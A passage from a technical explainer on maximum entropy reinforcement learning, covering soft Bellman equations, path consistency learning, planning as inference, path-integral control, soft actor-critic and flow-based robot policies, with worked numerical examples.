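The equation takes a plain average over the states the environment might produce and a log-sum-exp over the actions the agent might choose. Pitis's axioms establish the plain average only for base prospects, and he assumes it also holds when the agent will choose at random in the next state.

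### Why repeated updates converge

We can solve the equation by starting with any guess for V, computing Q from it, taking the log-sum-exp to get a new V, and repeating. For example, suppose there is a single state with three actions, which give rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and all lead back to that state, and let α = 1 and γ = 0.9. Each update then replaces V with 2.41 + 0.9V. Starting from zero, the guesses are 2.41, 4.57, 6.52 and so on, approaching 24.08. The error shrinks by a tenth with each update and is about 0.12 after 50 updates.

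The same thing happens in any finite problem. Kang (2026) gives a short proof in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. Suppose two guesses for V differ by at most d in any state. The values of Q computed from them differ by at most γd, since the rewards cancel and averaging over next states cannot increase the largest difference. The log-sum-exp never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs, so the new guesses also differ by at most γd. Repeated updates therefore make all guesses converge to a single solution. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017) also prove, in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, that this solution is the best score any policy can achieve.

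The argument fails without discounting. In the looping example, V = 2.41 + V has no solution. If every trajectory ends within a fixed number of steps, we can set γ = 1 and work backwards from the end, but if the problem can continue indefinitely, the value may be infinite. Suppose an agent can stop, which earns 0, or wait in either of two ways, each of which earns −1 and leads back to the same choice. An agent that maximized only reward would stop at once. At α = 1, the soft agent's value is finite, about 1.33, and it stops with probability 0.26 at each step. Once α reaches 1.44, the entropy from choosing between the two ways of waiting offsets the lost reward, and V becomes infinite. Pitis finds that when some actions have discount factors above 1, the soft Bellman equation similarly has no finite solution if the temperature is too high.

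Another way to avoid discounting is to maximise the average reward per step. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) restores convergence in that case by placing a condition on the environment. For any two combinations of state and action, the probability distributions over the next state must overlap by at least some minimum amount. Two guesses must then move closer together because part of the future is the same for both.

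### How much reward the agent gives up

The soft agent spends some of its time on worse actions, and we can limit how much this costs. Let n be the number of actions. The total discounted reward of the soft-optimal policy falls short of the best possible by at most

α log n / (1 − γ)

To see why, take a policy that is best for reward alone. Its score with entropy included is at least its reward, because entropy is never negative. The soft-optimal policy scores at least as high. At each step, at most α log n of its score is entropy, and adding this up over all steps with discounting gives the bound. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) gives an equally short proof for a penalty relative to any reference policy.

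The bound is often loose, particularly at low temperatures. In the looping example, the best possible total is 20, and the losses are:

| α | Bound on lost reward | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.99 | 4.25 |
| 0.5 | 5.49 | 1.49 |
| 0.2 | 2.20 | 0.07 |

Halving the temperature halves the bound, but the actual loss falls much faster. Müller and Cayci prove that in any finite discounted problem the loss shrinks exponentially in 1/α, at a rate that depends on the problem. They also prove that this rate is essentially the best possible. A designer can therefore expect to recover most of the lost reward without lowering the temperature as far as the simple bound suggests.

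### A two-step tree

Suppose an agent chooses between Left and Right, with α = 1 and no discounting. Going left earns nothing immediately and leads to a choice between two endings worth 1 each. Going right leads to a single ending worth 1.5.

We can work backwards. After going left, the agent has two equally good options, so V = log(e + e) = 1 + log 2, or about 1.693. After going right, it has only one option and V = 1.5. These are the Q values of the first move, so the agent goes left with probability

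exp(1.693) / [exp(1.693) + exp(1.5)] ≈ 0.548

The agent prefers Left, although the best ending is on the right, because having a choice between two endings adds log 2 to the value of Left when the temperature α is 1. In general the bonus is α log 2, which exceeds the 0.5 difference between the endings only when α is above about 0.72.

Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives:

| Path | Total reward | exp(total reward) | Probability |
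|---|---|---|---|
| Left, first ending | 1 | 2.72 | 0.274 |
| Left, second ending | 1 | 2.72 | 0.274 |
| Right | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.452 |

The right-hand path is the most likely single path. Each path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the agent behaves as if it made one softmax choice among three complete paths, even though it chose one step at a time.

This works because the intermediate values cancel. When γ = 1 and each action has a certain result, the log-probability of a step, times α, is its reward plus V at the next state minus V at the current one. Along a path, every V except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. V is zero at the end, so

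α log(path probability) = total reward − V(start)

Here V(start) is 2.294, the logarithm of the sum of the three exponentials, 9.92. With γ below 1, later log-probabilities carry smaller weights, so the sum is no longer the log-probability of the path. Randomness in the environment also breaks the simple proportionality in a way that matters for robot planning, as the next section explains.

The entropy bonus and the penalty for departing from a uniform reference policy lead to the same behaviour in a single choice but to different behaviour in the tree, because the number of options at the second step depends on the first move. The penalised agent assigns no extra value to having two endings on the left, so it values Left at only 1 and goes left with probability 0.378. Anyone who replaces a bonus with a penalty in a sequential problem should therefore check whether the number of available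 actions varies from state to state.

### Using log-probabilities as rewards

In a single choice, α log p(a) was a convenient reward function that reproduced the observed probabilities. The same trick works with sequences. Suppose we throw away the original rewards in the tree and pay the agent the log-probability of each action it takes:

| Action | Original reward | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
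| Go left | 0 | −0.601 |
| Either ending on the left | 1 | −0.693 |
| Go right | 0 | −0.794 |
| The ending on the right | 1.5 | 0 |

Each path on the left now has a total reward of −1.294, and the path on the right has a total of −0.794. Each total is 2.294 lower than before, so the path probabilities stay the same.

The equivalence holds in any Markov decision process, including those with discounting and random transitions. If the reward is α log π(a|s), then V = 0 in every state solves the soft Bellman equation, because Q equals the reward and the exponentials of Q/α are the action probabilities, which sum to one. The solution is unique, so the optimal policy is π again. The agent doesn't need to look ahead with these rewards, because α log π(a|s) is the soft advantage, which already includes the consequences of each action.

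However, the log-probabilities account for those consequences only in the environment that produced them. Suppose the tree changes so that both first moves lead to the ending worth 1.5. Under the original rewards, the two moves are now equally good, so the agent takes each half the time. Under the log-probability rewards, it still goes left with probability 0.548, because the reward for going left still includes the bonus for the two endings it used to lead to.

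### What is one-to-one and what is not

For a fixed temperature α, policies that give every action positive probability correspond one-to-one with soft advantages. Multiplying the log-probabilities by α gives the advantages, and exponentiating the advantages divided by α gives back the policy. The advantages must make the resulting probabilities sum to one in each state.

Rewards and Q-functions also correspond one-to-one, provided that the environment, the discount factor and the temperature are known. Each reward function has exactly one Q-function, as the convergence argument established. In the other direction, we can start with any Q-function, compute V as its log-sum-exp, and solve for the reward:

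r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) carries out the same inversion with the ordinary maximum in place of the log-sum-exp, so the softmax is not essential here. If the reward can also depend on the next state, some ambiguity about the reward remains. For example, an action that gives a reward of 2 or 0 depending on a fair coin has the same Q as one that always gives 1. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that Q determines the reward only up to changes that leave its average over next states the same.

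Similarly, for any fixed policy, optimal or not, each reward function has exactly one Q-function. *IQ-Learn* (2021), a paper on imitating experts, uses this result to search over Q-functions instead of rewards. *SequenceMatch* (2023) proves it by writing the relation between Q and the reward as a matrix equation. With the policy fixed, the expected future value is a linear function of Q plus a known entropy term, and discounting ensures that the equation has exactly one solution.

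Policies and rewards do not correspond one-to-one. A policy determines Q − V, but it leaves V free. Choose any number V(s) for each state, set Q(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s), and solve for the reward:

r(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

Every reward function of this form has π as its soft-optimal policy. A problem with 10 states and 3 actions in each has 30 rewards, but the policy contains only 20 free probabilities, so the observer is missing 10 numbers, one per state, compared with one in a single choice. The terms in V are an example of *potential shaping* with potential −V, which adds the discounted potential of the next state and subtracts that of the current one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that policies computed from advantages do not change under potential shaping. A later section covers the full set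 of rewards that produce the same policy.

### Path consistency

In 2017, two papers used these identities to connect the main families of reinforcement learning algorithms. *Policy gradient* methods adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely if they led to high rewards. *Q-learning* methods estimate Q by moving each estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state, then derive the policy from the estimates.

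According to Nachum and colleagues, policy gradient methods are fairly stable but need a lot of fresh data because they have to evaluate the current policy. Q-learning can reuse data from any source, such as old attempts or a human expert, but it can become unstable when it uses a neural network to estimate values.

Their proposal starts from the soft advantage identity. In an environment without luck, the optimal policy and values satisfy

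V(s) = r(s, a) − α log π(a|s) + γV(s′)

for every action, including bad ones. Applying the identity repeatedly extends it to any path:

V(start) = Σ γᵗ [r(sₜ, aₜ) − α log π(aₜ|sₜ)] + γᵏ V(state after k steps)

In the tree, the left-hand path earns 1 and has a log-probability of −1.294, while the right-hand path earns 1.5 and has a log-probability of −0.794. Subtracting the log-probability from the reward gives V(start) = 2.294 on both paths. If the agent maximised reward alone, the starting value would be 1.5, but a trajectory that went left would earn only 1 and so give the wrong estimate. Nachum and colleagues make this objection to the usual multi-step form of Q-learning, in which rewards that follow a poor action no longer match the optimal values. The log-probability terms correct for this mismatch.

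They also prove the converse, that if a policy and a set of values satisfy the one-step identity for every state and action, both are optimal. An algorithm can therefore search for the optimal policy by reducing violations of the identity. Their *path consistency learning* adjusts the policy and values to reduce the squared difference between the identity's two sides, on both new and stored trajectories. A variant trains a single model of Q and computes the policy and V from it. With one-step paths, this variant becomes a form of *soft Q-learning*, which is Q-learning with the log-sum-exp in place of the maximum.

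Nachum and colleagues tested the method on a randomly generated decision tree 20 levels deep and on tasks such as copying, reversing and adding strings of symbols. It performed about as well as A3C, a standard policy gradient method, on some of the easier tasks and clearly better on the harder ones, and it beat a Q-learning baseline on every task. Adding 10 expert trajectories to the stored data helped considerably on the hardest tasks. The problems were small, and most were tested with five training runs per method, so the experiments are better evidence that the idea works than that it beats the alternatives in general. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a follow-up called Trust-PCL replaced entropy with relative entropy (the KL divergence) and handled standard continuous control tasks.

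The identity requires a positive temperature, and in a random environment it holds only on average over the next state. Squaring the error of each observed transition can therefore bias the learned values. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 2, with equal probability, and γ = 1. With the correct values, the average error is zero, but each observed transition has an error of 1 or −1, so the average squared error is 1. Training can then reduce the squared error by making the two states' values more alike, even though they were already correct. Nachum and colleagues acknowledge this bias and note that Q-learning has a similar problem, for which others have proposed remedies.

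### Policy gradients and soft Q-learning

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, showed that under certain conditions policy gradient methods and soft Q-learning make the same update on average. They wanted to explain why Q-learning often works well even though its estimates of Q are very inaccurate. Part of the answer may be that Q-learning is implicitly a policy gradient method.

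The estimated Q equals V + α log π, where V and π are the log-sum-exp and the softmax of the same estimates. When Q-learning updates Q to reduce its squared error, the update therefore has two parts. The part that acts through log π is α times the policy gradient, and the part that acts through V reduces the squared error in the state's value.

We can check this at α = 1 with three actions, A, B and C, whose rewards are 2, 1 and 0. If all three estimates start at zero, the agent chooses each action with probability one third. The average Q-learning update changes each estimate by the step size times the action's probability times its error. In units of the step size, the estimates therefore rise by 0.67, 0.33 and 0. On the same scale, the policy gradient raises A by 0.33, leaves B unchanged and lowers C by 0.33. The state's value is 1.10 according to the estimates, but the policy achieves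 2.10, so correcting V raises all three estimates by 0.33. Adding the two parts gives 0.67, 0.33 and 0, which matches the Q-learning update.

The proof requires the agent to act according to the softmax of its current Q estimates, at the same temperature that appears in the objective. The data must come from that policy, so the result does not cover Q-learning on old or expert data. The algorithm must also treat the targets for Q as fixed while it computes the update. The updates match only in expectation, so those computed from a particular batch can differ.

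Soft Q-learning also fixes the relative size of the two parts of its update, giving the value error a weight of 1/α relative to the policy gradient. At α = 0.01 the weight is 100, whereas Schulman and colleagues normally used 0.5. The larger weight made learning unstable for both soft Q-learning and a policy gradient method, so they rescaled the two parts of the Q-learning update to match their usual settings before comparing the methods on Atari games. The learning curves were almost identical in most games. This supports the equivalence in practice, but for a modified form of soft Q-learning.

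For the equivalence to hold, the policy gradient must also count future entropy. Many implementations reward only the entropy of the current choice and ignore how an action affects later entropy. Schulman and colleagues compared the two versions over 320 million frames of play and found that including future entropy gave the same or possibly better performance, although they had tuned the settings for the version without it.

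Schulman and colleagues also compared standard Q-learning with two soft versions, one with an entropy bonus and one with a penalty for departing from a uniform policy. The version with the bonus seemed slightly better than standard Q-learning at α = 0.1, and the version with the penalty was worse. The two soft versions differ only by a constant reward at each step, but a positive constant encourages the agent to prolong episodes. The researchers had only two runs per game, and they concluded that the benefit of the bonus may have come from that constant.

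## How do robots plan with a maximum entropy model?

In an environment without randomness, the softmax policy gives each path a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. A robot can therefore plan by working out which paths are probable, using one of several methods that engineers have borrowed from statistics. These methods can fail badly when randomness affects the outcome.

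### Planning as inference

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds an imaginary observation to every step of a trajectory, which records whether the step is "optimal". The probability that it is optimal is exp(r(s, a)/α). A probability can't exceed one, so no reward can be positive. Subtracting the largest reward from every reward ensures this.

Now suppose someone tells us that every step of a trajectory was optimal. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each trajectory becomes proportional to

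(probability of its transitions) × exp(total reward/α)

The robot can plan by inferring how likely each action is, given that every step from now on is optimal. It works backwards from the last step, computing the probability of staying optimal from each state and action. Levine shows that the logarithms of these probabilities behave like soft values. If the environment has no randomness and every state offers the same number of actions, the resulting policy is the softmax policy of the previous section.

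### A gamble

The equivalence no longer holds when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a robot can choose a safe action with a reward of 0 or a gamble with a reward of +5 with probability 0.1 and −5 otherwise. The gamble's average reward is −4.

If we set α = 1 and subtract 5 from each reward, the exponentials can be read as the probability that a step is optimal, which is 1 for a win, 0.0067 for the safe action and 0.00005 for a loss. The gamble produces an optimal step about 10 per cent of the time, 15 times as often as the safe action does. If both actions were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the robot gambled, given that the step was optimal, is 94 per cent. A robot that uses this posterior as its policy will gamble 94 per cent of the time and lose 3.75 per turn on average. The soft Bellman policy puts the gamble's average reward, −4, in the exponent and gambles only about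 2 per cent of the time.

There is nothing wrong with the use of Bayes' rule here. The gamble really is more likely to produce an "optimal" step. The trouble is that an action's chance of being optimal depends on the average of exp(reward/α), and in that average a rare large win outweighs many losses. In Levine's derivation, the backward calculation uses

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + α log Σ P(s′|s, a) exp(V(s′)/α)

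where the soft Bellman equation has a plain average of V. This formula values the gamble at 2.70.

According to Levine, the robot plans as though it had some control over its luck. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of events as well as actions. If the robot gambled and the step was optimal, it almost certainly won. The robot therefore treats the chance of winning as nearly 1 instead of 0.1, and subtracts a penalty of log 10, or 2.30, from the reward of 5 to get the value of 2.70.

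Lowering the temperature makes this worse:

| α | Value of the gamble when conditioning on success | Chance of gambling when conditioning on success | Chance of gambling under the soft Bellman policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3.41 | 41.5% | 40.1% |
| 1 | 2.70 | 93.7% | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | 4.54 | 99%+ | under 0.001% |

The two methods nearly agree at high temperatures. When the temperature α is below about 2.28, the robot that conditions on success prefers the gamble, and its probability of gambling approaches one as α approaches zero.

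### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine fixes this by considering only the trajectory distributions that a robot could produce. Each combines the true transition probabilities with some policy. The robot picks the policy that minimizes the KL divergence from its trajectory distribution to the posterior.

The true transition probabilities appear in both distributions, so they cancel in the log-ratio. This leaves expected reward plus α times entropy, which is maximised by the policy that solves the soft Bellman equation. In the gamble, a policy that gambles with probability g scores −4g plus its entropy, and this score is highest at g = 0.018.

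Statisticians call this kind of approximation structured variational inference. The robot no longer computes the exact posterior, because that posterior includes lucky outcomes the robot can't bring about.

### When planning becomes linear

The soft Bellman equation is hard to solve in general because it contains a log-sum-exp. In 2006 Emanuel Todorov described a class of problems in which taking an exponential removes the log-sum-exp. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) gives the set-up. The robot chooses the probabilities of the next state directly, without separate actions. If it does nothing, it follows its *passive dynamics* p₀, such as rolling or drifting, which serve as a reference policy over next states. Departing from them incurs a penalty of α times the KL divergence of the chosen probabilities from p₀.

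Define the *desirability* of a state as z(s) = exp(V(s)/α). If the reward depends only on the state, then

z(s) = exp(r(s)/α) Σ p₀(s′|s) z(s′)

This equation is linear in z. After solving for z, the robot multiplies the passive probability of each transition by the desirability of the next state, then rescales the results to sum to one, as *Goal Kernel Planning* (2020) describes.

Suppose a cleaning robot is in a corridor of two cells, with stairs beyond the left cell and a charging dock beyond the right one. Left alone, it drifts either way with equal probability. Each step costs 0.5, falling down the stairs costs 5 and docking costs nothing. With α = 1, the equations are

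z(left) = 0.607 × ½ × [0.0067 + z(right)]

z(right) = 0.607 × ½ × [z(left) + 1]

The solution is z(left) = 0.104 and z(right) = 0.335. In the left cell, the robot moves away from the stairs with probability 0.335/(0.335 + 0.0067) ≈ 0.98. In the right cell, it moves to the dock with probability 1/(1 + 0.104) ≈ 0.91.

A discount factor γ would raise z on the right-hand side to the power γ, making the equation nonlinear. *Ground States of Quantum Many Body Lattice Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes this point while applying the same equations to quantum physics. Levine adds that the computational advantage disappears when there are too many states to list.

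A more serious limitation is that the method lets the robot choose any probabilities for the next state, even for events it does not control. In the gamble, it could again make a win nearly certain for a penalty of 2.30. The method therefore works best for robots whose actions almost completely determine what happens next.

### Path integrals

The robot could also estimate a cell's desirability, z, without solving any equations. Substituting the equation for z into itself repeatedly shows that z is the average of exp(total reward/α) over random, uncontrolled walks from that cell, so the robot could simulate many of these walks and take the average.

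Bert Kappen derived the counterpart for continuous motion in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (2005). Finding the optimal continuous motion normally requires solving a nonlinear partial differential equation. *Optimal and Learning Control for Autonomous Robots* (2017) shows that a logarithmic change of variable makes this equation linear if the control enters the motion linearly and its cost is quadratic. *A Topology-Guided Path Integral Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) estimates both the desirability and the best control from sampled trajectories. The term "path integral" comes from quantum mechanics, where it also refers to adding up contributions from every possible path.

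The quadratic control cost is a scaled KL divergence. Suppose a robot commands a force u and its motor adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The KL divergence between the distributions of force with and without the command is u²/(2σ²), so the control cost must be α times this amount. With α = 1 and σ = 0.5, a command of size 1 has a control cost of 2. At a given temperature α, the designer can't set the control cost and the noise independently, and halving σ quadruples the control cost of every command.

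Noise can also change when a robot should choose between two routes. Suppose a robot approaches a wall with narrow doors at −1 and +1, and must pass through one of them at a fixed time. Random disturbances move it sideways with variance ν per unit of time. While more than 1/ν of the time remains, the robot should steer towards the middle, because later disturbances may undo an early choice. After that, it should head for the closer door. If ν is 0.5, the switch happens with 2 units of time left. Kappen calls this kind of switch symmetry breaking.

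### A path integral controller, step by step

Most uncontrolled trajectories of a fast car end up off the road, so averaging over them would waste nearly every sample. *Model predictive path integral control* instead samples near the current plan and replans constantly. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, used it to drive a car one-fifth of normal size around a dirt track. *Aggressive Deep Driving* (2017) describes the same loop, which runs as follows:

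1. Start with a planned sequence of steering and throttle commands, usually left over from the previous step.
2. Make many variants of the plan by adding random noise to its commands.
3. Simulate each variant with a model of the car and add up its costs, such as a penalty for leaving the track.
4. Give each variant a weight proportional to exp(−cost/α), scaled so that the weights sum to one.
5. Take the weighted average of the variants as the new plan.
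6. Carry out the first command, measure where the car is now, and start again.

Suppose three variants have costs of 1, 2 and 4, and α = 1. Their weights are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. If their first commands are to steer 10 degrees left, 2 degrees left and 15 degrees right, the car steers 7.0 degrees left. At α = 0.2, the best variant would have a weight of 0.993, so the car would almost copy it. The weights also need a correction for the cost of control, because the variants are spread around the current plan rather than the uncontrolled motion.

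The average comes from the same mathematics as the reference policy. Williams and colleagues prove that the best distribution over plans is the uncontrolled distribution reweighted by exp(−cost/α). The controller can only set the centre of a Gaussian, so it uses the Gaussian closest to the best distribution, which is the one with the same mean.

Williams and colleagues ran the loop 40 times a second on a graphics processor and reported results from more than 1,700 laps, or over 100 kilometres. Their method needs no derivatives, so the cost can jump at the edge of the track. The common alternative at the time was to plan a path and then have a separate controller follow it. They object that such a planner uses only a rough model of how the car moves, so it may choose a path that the car can't follow or rule out a fast one that it can.

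Averaging is risky when there are two good routes. If half the weight goes to plans that pass a tree on the left and half to plans that pass it on the right, the average plan hits the tree. Levine describes the same fault in a family of learning methods that fit a policy to reward-weighted samples. If the rewards are high at −1 and +1 but low at 0, these methods can centre the policy on 0. Replanning helps the car because noise will usually put it slightly to one side, which makes one route better.

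The gamble can also return if the simulator draws random events, such as whether a patch of ice holds. The variants with lucky draws then get the largest weights, so the car plans as though the ice were likely to hold. Scoring each variant by its average cost over several simulations avoids this.

### Soft actor-critic

A path integral controller needs a model of the robot and must replan at every step. *Soft actor-critic*, which Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018, instead learns a policy from experience. Robot actions, such as the torque on a joint, are usually continuous, so the method can't sum exp(Q/α) over a short list of actions. It therefore trains two neural networks, a *critic* that estimates Q and an *actor* that chooses actions.

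The robot acts and stores what happens. For each stored transition, the critic moves its estimate of Q towards

r(s, a) + γ[Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)]

where a′ is an action that the actor would take next. On average, the term in brackets equals the soft value of the next state under the current policy. The actor then changes its policy to reduce the KL divergence from that policy to the softmax of Q. The normalising constant of the softmax is the same for every policy, so the actor can ignore it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Max-Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching and A Case Study on LQR*, note that alternating the two updates leads to the optimal soft policy if each one is exact.

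The actor is usually a Gaussian, which has a single peak. If there are two good routes around the tree, the direction of the KL divergence tends to make the actor learn only one of them, rather than average the two and hit the tree.

Haarnoja and colleagues tested the method on physical robots in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2019). A four-legged Minitaur robot learned to walk in about two hours of practice, without a simulator. It practised only on flat ground but could then handle slopes and small obstacles. A robot hand learned to turn a valve to a target position from camera images in about 20 hours. When the researchers supplied the valve's position directly, the hand needed about 3 hours, compared with 7.4 hours for a policy gradient method in earlier work. The entropy term may not account for all of the speed, since the method also reuses old experience, as Q-learning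 does.

### Why randomness may help

The simplest benefit of a maximum entropy model is that it makes a robot explore. A robot that always takes the action with the highest estimated value may never discover a better one. Choosing actions with a softmax avoids this, because the robot still occasionally tries actions with low estimated values. Many older methods learned ordinary values and applied a softmax only when choosing actions. Levine points out that this doesn't maximise reward plus entropy, because the values ignore future entropy.

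Randomness also keeps several solutions available. Levine describes a simulated four-legged robot, from a 2017 paper by Haarnoja and colleagues, that was rewarded for speed in any direction. Ordinary reinforcement learning would teach it to run in one arbitrary direction. The maximum entropy policy runs in all directions with equal probability, which makes it a better starting point for later training to run in a particular direction.

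Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, show this benefit in a task where a robot pushes a puck to a goal. They trained one policy with an entropy bonus and one without, then put an obstacle in the way. The policy without the bonus always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The policy with the bonus used many routes, and some of them still worked.

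The entropy bonus also provably protects against certain changes in the reward. Up to a constant, a policy's reward plus entropy equals its reward under the worst reward function in a certain set. An opponent choosing from this set can lower each reward only by a limited amount, and raising some rewards lets it lower others further.

For a single choice we can work this out exactly. Take rewards of 2, 1 and 0 at α = 1, and let the opponent pick any new rewards for which the sum of exp(old reward − new reward) is at most 3. Leaving the rewards alone uses up the whole allowance. The worst cases are:

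| Policy | Reward before the change | Reward after the worst change |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best action | 2.00 | 0.90 |
| Each action equally often | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Softmax | 1.58 | 1.31 |

The opponent's best move against the softmax policy is to set all three rewards to 1.31, which lowers the first reward but raises the other two. If the policy always takes the first action, the opponent can lower that action's reward by 1.10 and raise only rewards that the agent never collects. The softmax policy has the best worst case of any policy, though the opponent's unusual budget was chosen to fit the entropy term.

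The guarantee is weaker for changes in the environment's dynamics. To make a robot robust for a positive reward r, the designer must train it on a more pessimistic reward, which adds the entropy of the next state to log r divided by the number of steps. The logarithm penalizes very low rewards especially heavily. Computing the entropy of the next state requires knowing the dynamics, but the designer can drop this term if the environment is equally noisy everywhere. Eysenbach and Levine prove a lower bound on how well the policy performs under altered dynamics. The bound covers a wider range of alterations when the policy has higher entropy, and they find that robustness requires a relatively large temperature. They do not claim that this is the best way to make a robot robust.

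*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves more generally that, for any set of reward functions, there is some reward whose maximum entropy policy is the most robust policy for the whole set. But the proof uses the robust policy's log-probabilities as the reward, so a designer would have to find that policy before using the result.

### When it hurts

Acting randomly loses reward on every step. Suppose a robot loses ka²/2 of reward when a joint misses its ideal position by a. The softmax policy is then a Gaussian with variance α/k, and the average loss is α/2 per joint, whatever the joint's sensitivity k. A robot with 20 such joints at α = 0.1 loses 1 unit of reward per step. Engineers often let the robot explore at random during training and use the mean action afterwards. Levine notes that this gives exactly the best deterministic policy when the motion is linear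 and the reward is quadratic, but not in general. For example, when a robot can pass a tree on either side, the mean action may again be the worst one.

*Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Taricco, 2026) reviews other cases in which entropy is harmful. Entropy can slow a robot down once the robot knows a good solution, or reward variety that has nothing to do with the task. It is especially risky when the robot must learn from a fixed set of recordings, because a highly random policy chooses actions that the recordings don't contain. The estimates of Q for those actions may be badly wrong, and the robot can't correct them without new experience.

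### Diffusion and flow policies

A Gaussian actor can't represent two separate good routes. Recent work replaces it with the kinds of models used to generate images, because these can produce distributions with several peaks. A *diffusion policy* starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until an action remains. A *flow policy* also starts from noise, but moves it to an action by following a velocity learned for every point.

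Diffusion and flow models are difficult to combine with the maximum entropy objective for two reasons. Training such a model normally requires examples from the target distribution, but here the target is the softmax of Q, which the robot can evaluate only up to a constant. The entropy term also requires the log-probability of each action, which these models don't give directly.

Zhang and colleagues solve the first problem by sampling actions from the current policy and giving more weight to those that are more probable under the softmax of Q. They prove that the error shrinks as the number of samples grows, but that it can be large if the current policy is very different from the target. They solve the second problem by tracking how much the flow compresses or spreads the actions as it turns noise into actions, which gives the log-probability. Their case study has linear motion and quadratic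 costs, where the optimal policy is a Gaussian. They can use it to check that the method finds the right answer, but not to show an advantage over a Gaussian actor.

*Boosting Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning via One-Step Flow Matching* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on a task with four equally good goals. Soft actor-critic always went to the same goal. The paper's method, FLAME, reached all four, but a version without the entropy term reached only one. In this task, a flexible policy still needed an entropy bonus to keep all the solutions.

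They also compared methods on ten simulated control tasks, with five training runs each. FLAME-R computes log-probabilities more carefully. FLAME-M learns to produce an action in a single step, but uses five steps to estimate its log-probability during training. The table shows results for three of the tasks, with SDAC as an example of a diffusion policy. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Humanoid | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Time per action (ms) | Training time (min) |
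|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 4,623 | 11,380 | −30.5 | 0.037 | 26 |
| SDAC | 5,590 | 11,166 | −38.1 | 0.884 | 63 |
| FLAME-R | 6,987 | 11,945 | −30.1 | 0.134 | 72 |
| FLAME-M | 6,301 | 10,600 | −22.7 | 0.085 | 107 |

The gain on Humanoid is large. But TD3, an older method with a deterministic actor, scored 5,824 there, so soft actor-critic's low score can't be due only to its single peak. On HalfCheetah, FLAME-R's lead over soft actor-critic is only slightly larger than the variation between runs. The soft actor-critic baseline also scored −67 on a simple reaching task where most methods scored between −3 and −8, which suggests something went wrong with the baseline.

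FLAME chooses actions several times faster than the diffusion policy. A controller that acts 40 times a second has 25 milliseconds per action, so both methods are easily fast enough on the graphics card that Li and colleagues used. The extra speed would matter more for larger networks or for the slower computers on board a robot. Li and colleagues leave more complex, real-world robots to future work.

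*Conditional Flow Models for Offline Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses flows to model the environment instead of the policy. The method learns the distributions of the reward and the next state from a fixed set of recordings, then uses samples from them to solve the soft Bellman equation. It needs the whole distributions because the equation averages the values of the next states. In the earlier gamble, a model that predicted only the average outcome would give a loss of 4, which never happens. The paper reports competitive results on simulated control tasks, including HalfCheetah.

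### Planning by adding energies

We can also write the softmax in terms of *energy*, a number that is low for good plans, with each plan's probability proportional to exp(−energy). Dai and Du describe combining requirements by adding their energies, which multiplies the corresponding unnormalised probabilities. An engineer can train one energy on plausible robot movements, then add another for the destination and a third for obstacles. If we treat the learned energy as defining a reference distribution over movements, the added energies act like negative rewards. The engineer can give the robot a new goal by changing the added energies, without retraining the learned one.

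*Planning with Sequence Models through Iterative Energy Minimization* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach with a system called LEAP. The researchers trained a model on near-optimal demonstrations to predict missing actions from the actions before and after them. A plan's energy is the sum of the negative log-probabilities the model gives its actions. To plan, LEAP starts with a blank sequence, then repeatedly hides some actions and draws replacements from the model. It can therefore change an early action based on later ones, unlike a model that generates actions only in order.

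In BabyAI, a simulated grid world, LEAP reached the goal 95.0 per cent of the time in one of the easier tasks, compared with 81.5 per cent for the best alternative and 61.5 per cent for plain imitation. In a large maze the figures were 42.5, 30.5 and 18.0 per cent. If a cell becomes dangerous after training, LEAP can avoid it by adding an energy that is high for any plan that enters the cell. Chen and colleagues also add the energies of two trained models, each of which accounts for different obstacles, to find a plan that avoids them all.

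Dai and Du warn that the scales of the energies matter. If the learned energy of one route is 5 lower than that of another, and an obstacle on the first route adds only 3, the robot is still about 7 times as likely to take the blocked route. Two models trained on similar demonstrations also encode some of the same preferences, and adding their energies counts those preferences twice, which has the same effect as halving the temperature.

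A model trained only on successful trajectories can also overestimate a gamble's chance of success, because its examples leave out the gambles that failed. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that planners based on sequence models have difficulty in random environments.

### Robots that imitate

Many diffusion and flow policies on physical robots don't use the maximum entropy model. The policies in *Diffusion Policy* (2023), by Cheng Chi and colleagues, learned from demonstrations, as did π0, a 2025 flow model for general robot control. Their training makes recorded actions more probable and uses no reward, temperature or entropy bonus. They may use the same type of network as FLAME, but their action probabilities reflect the demonstrations rather than a reward function.

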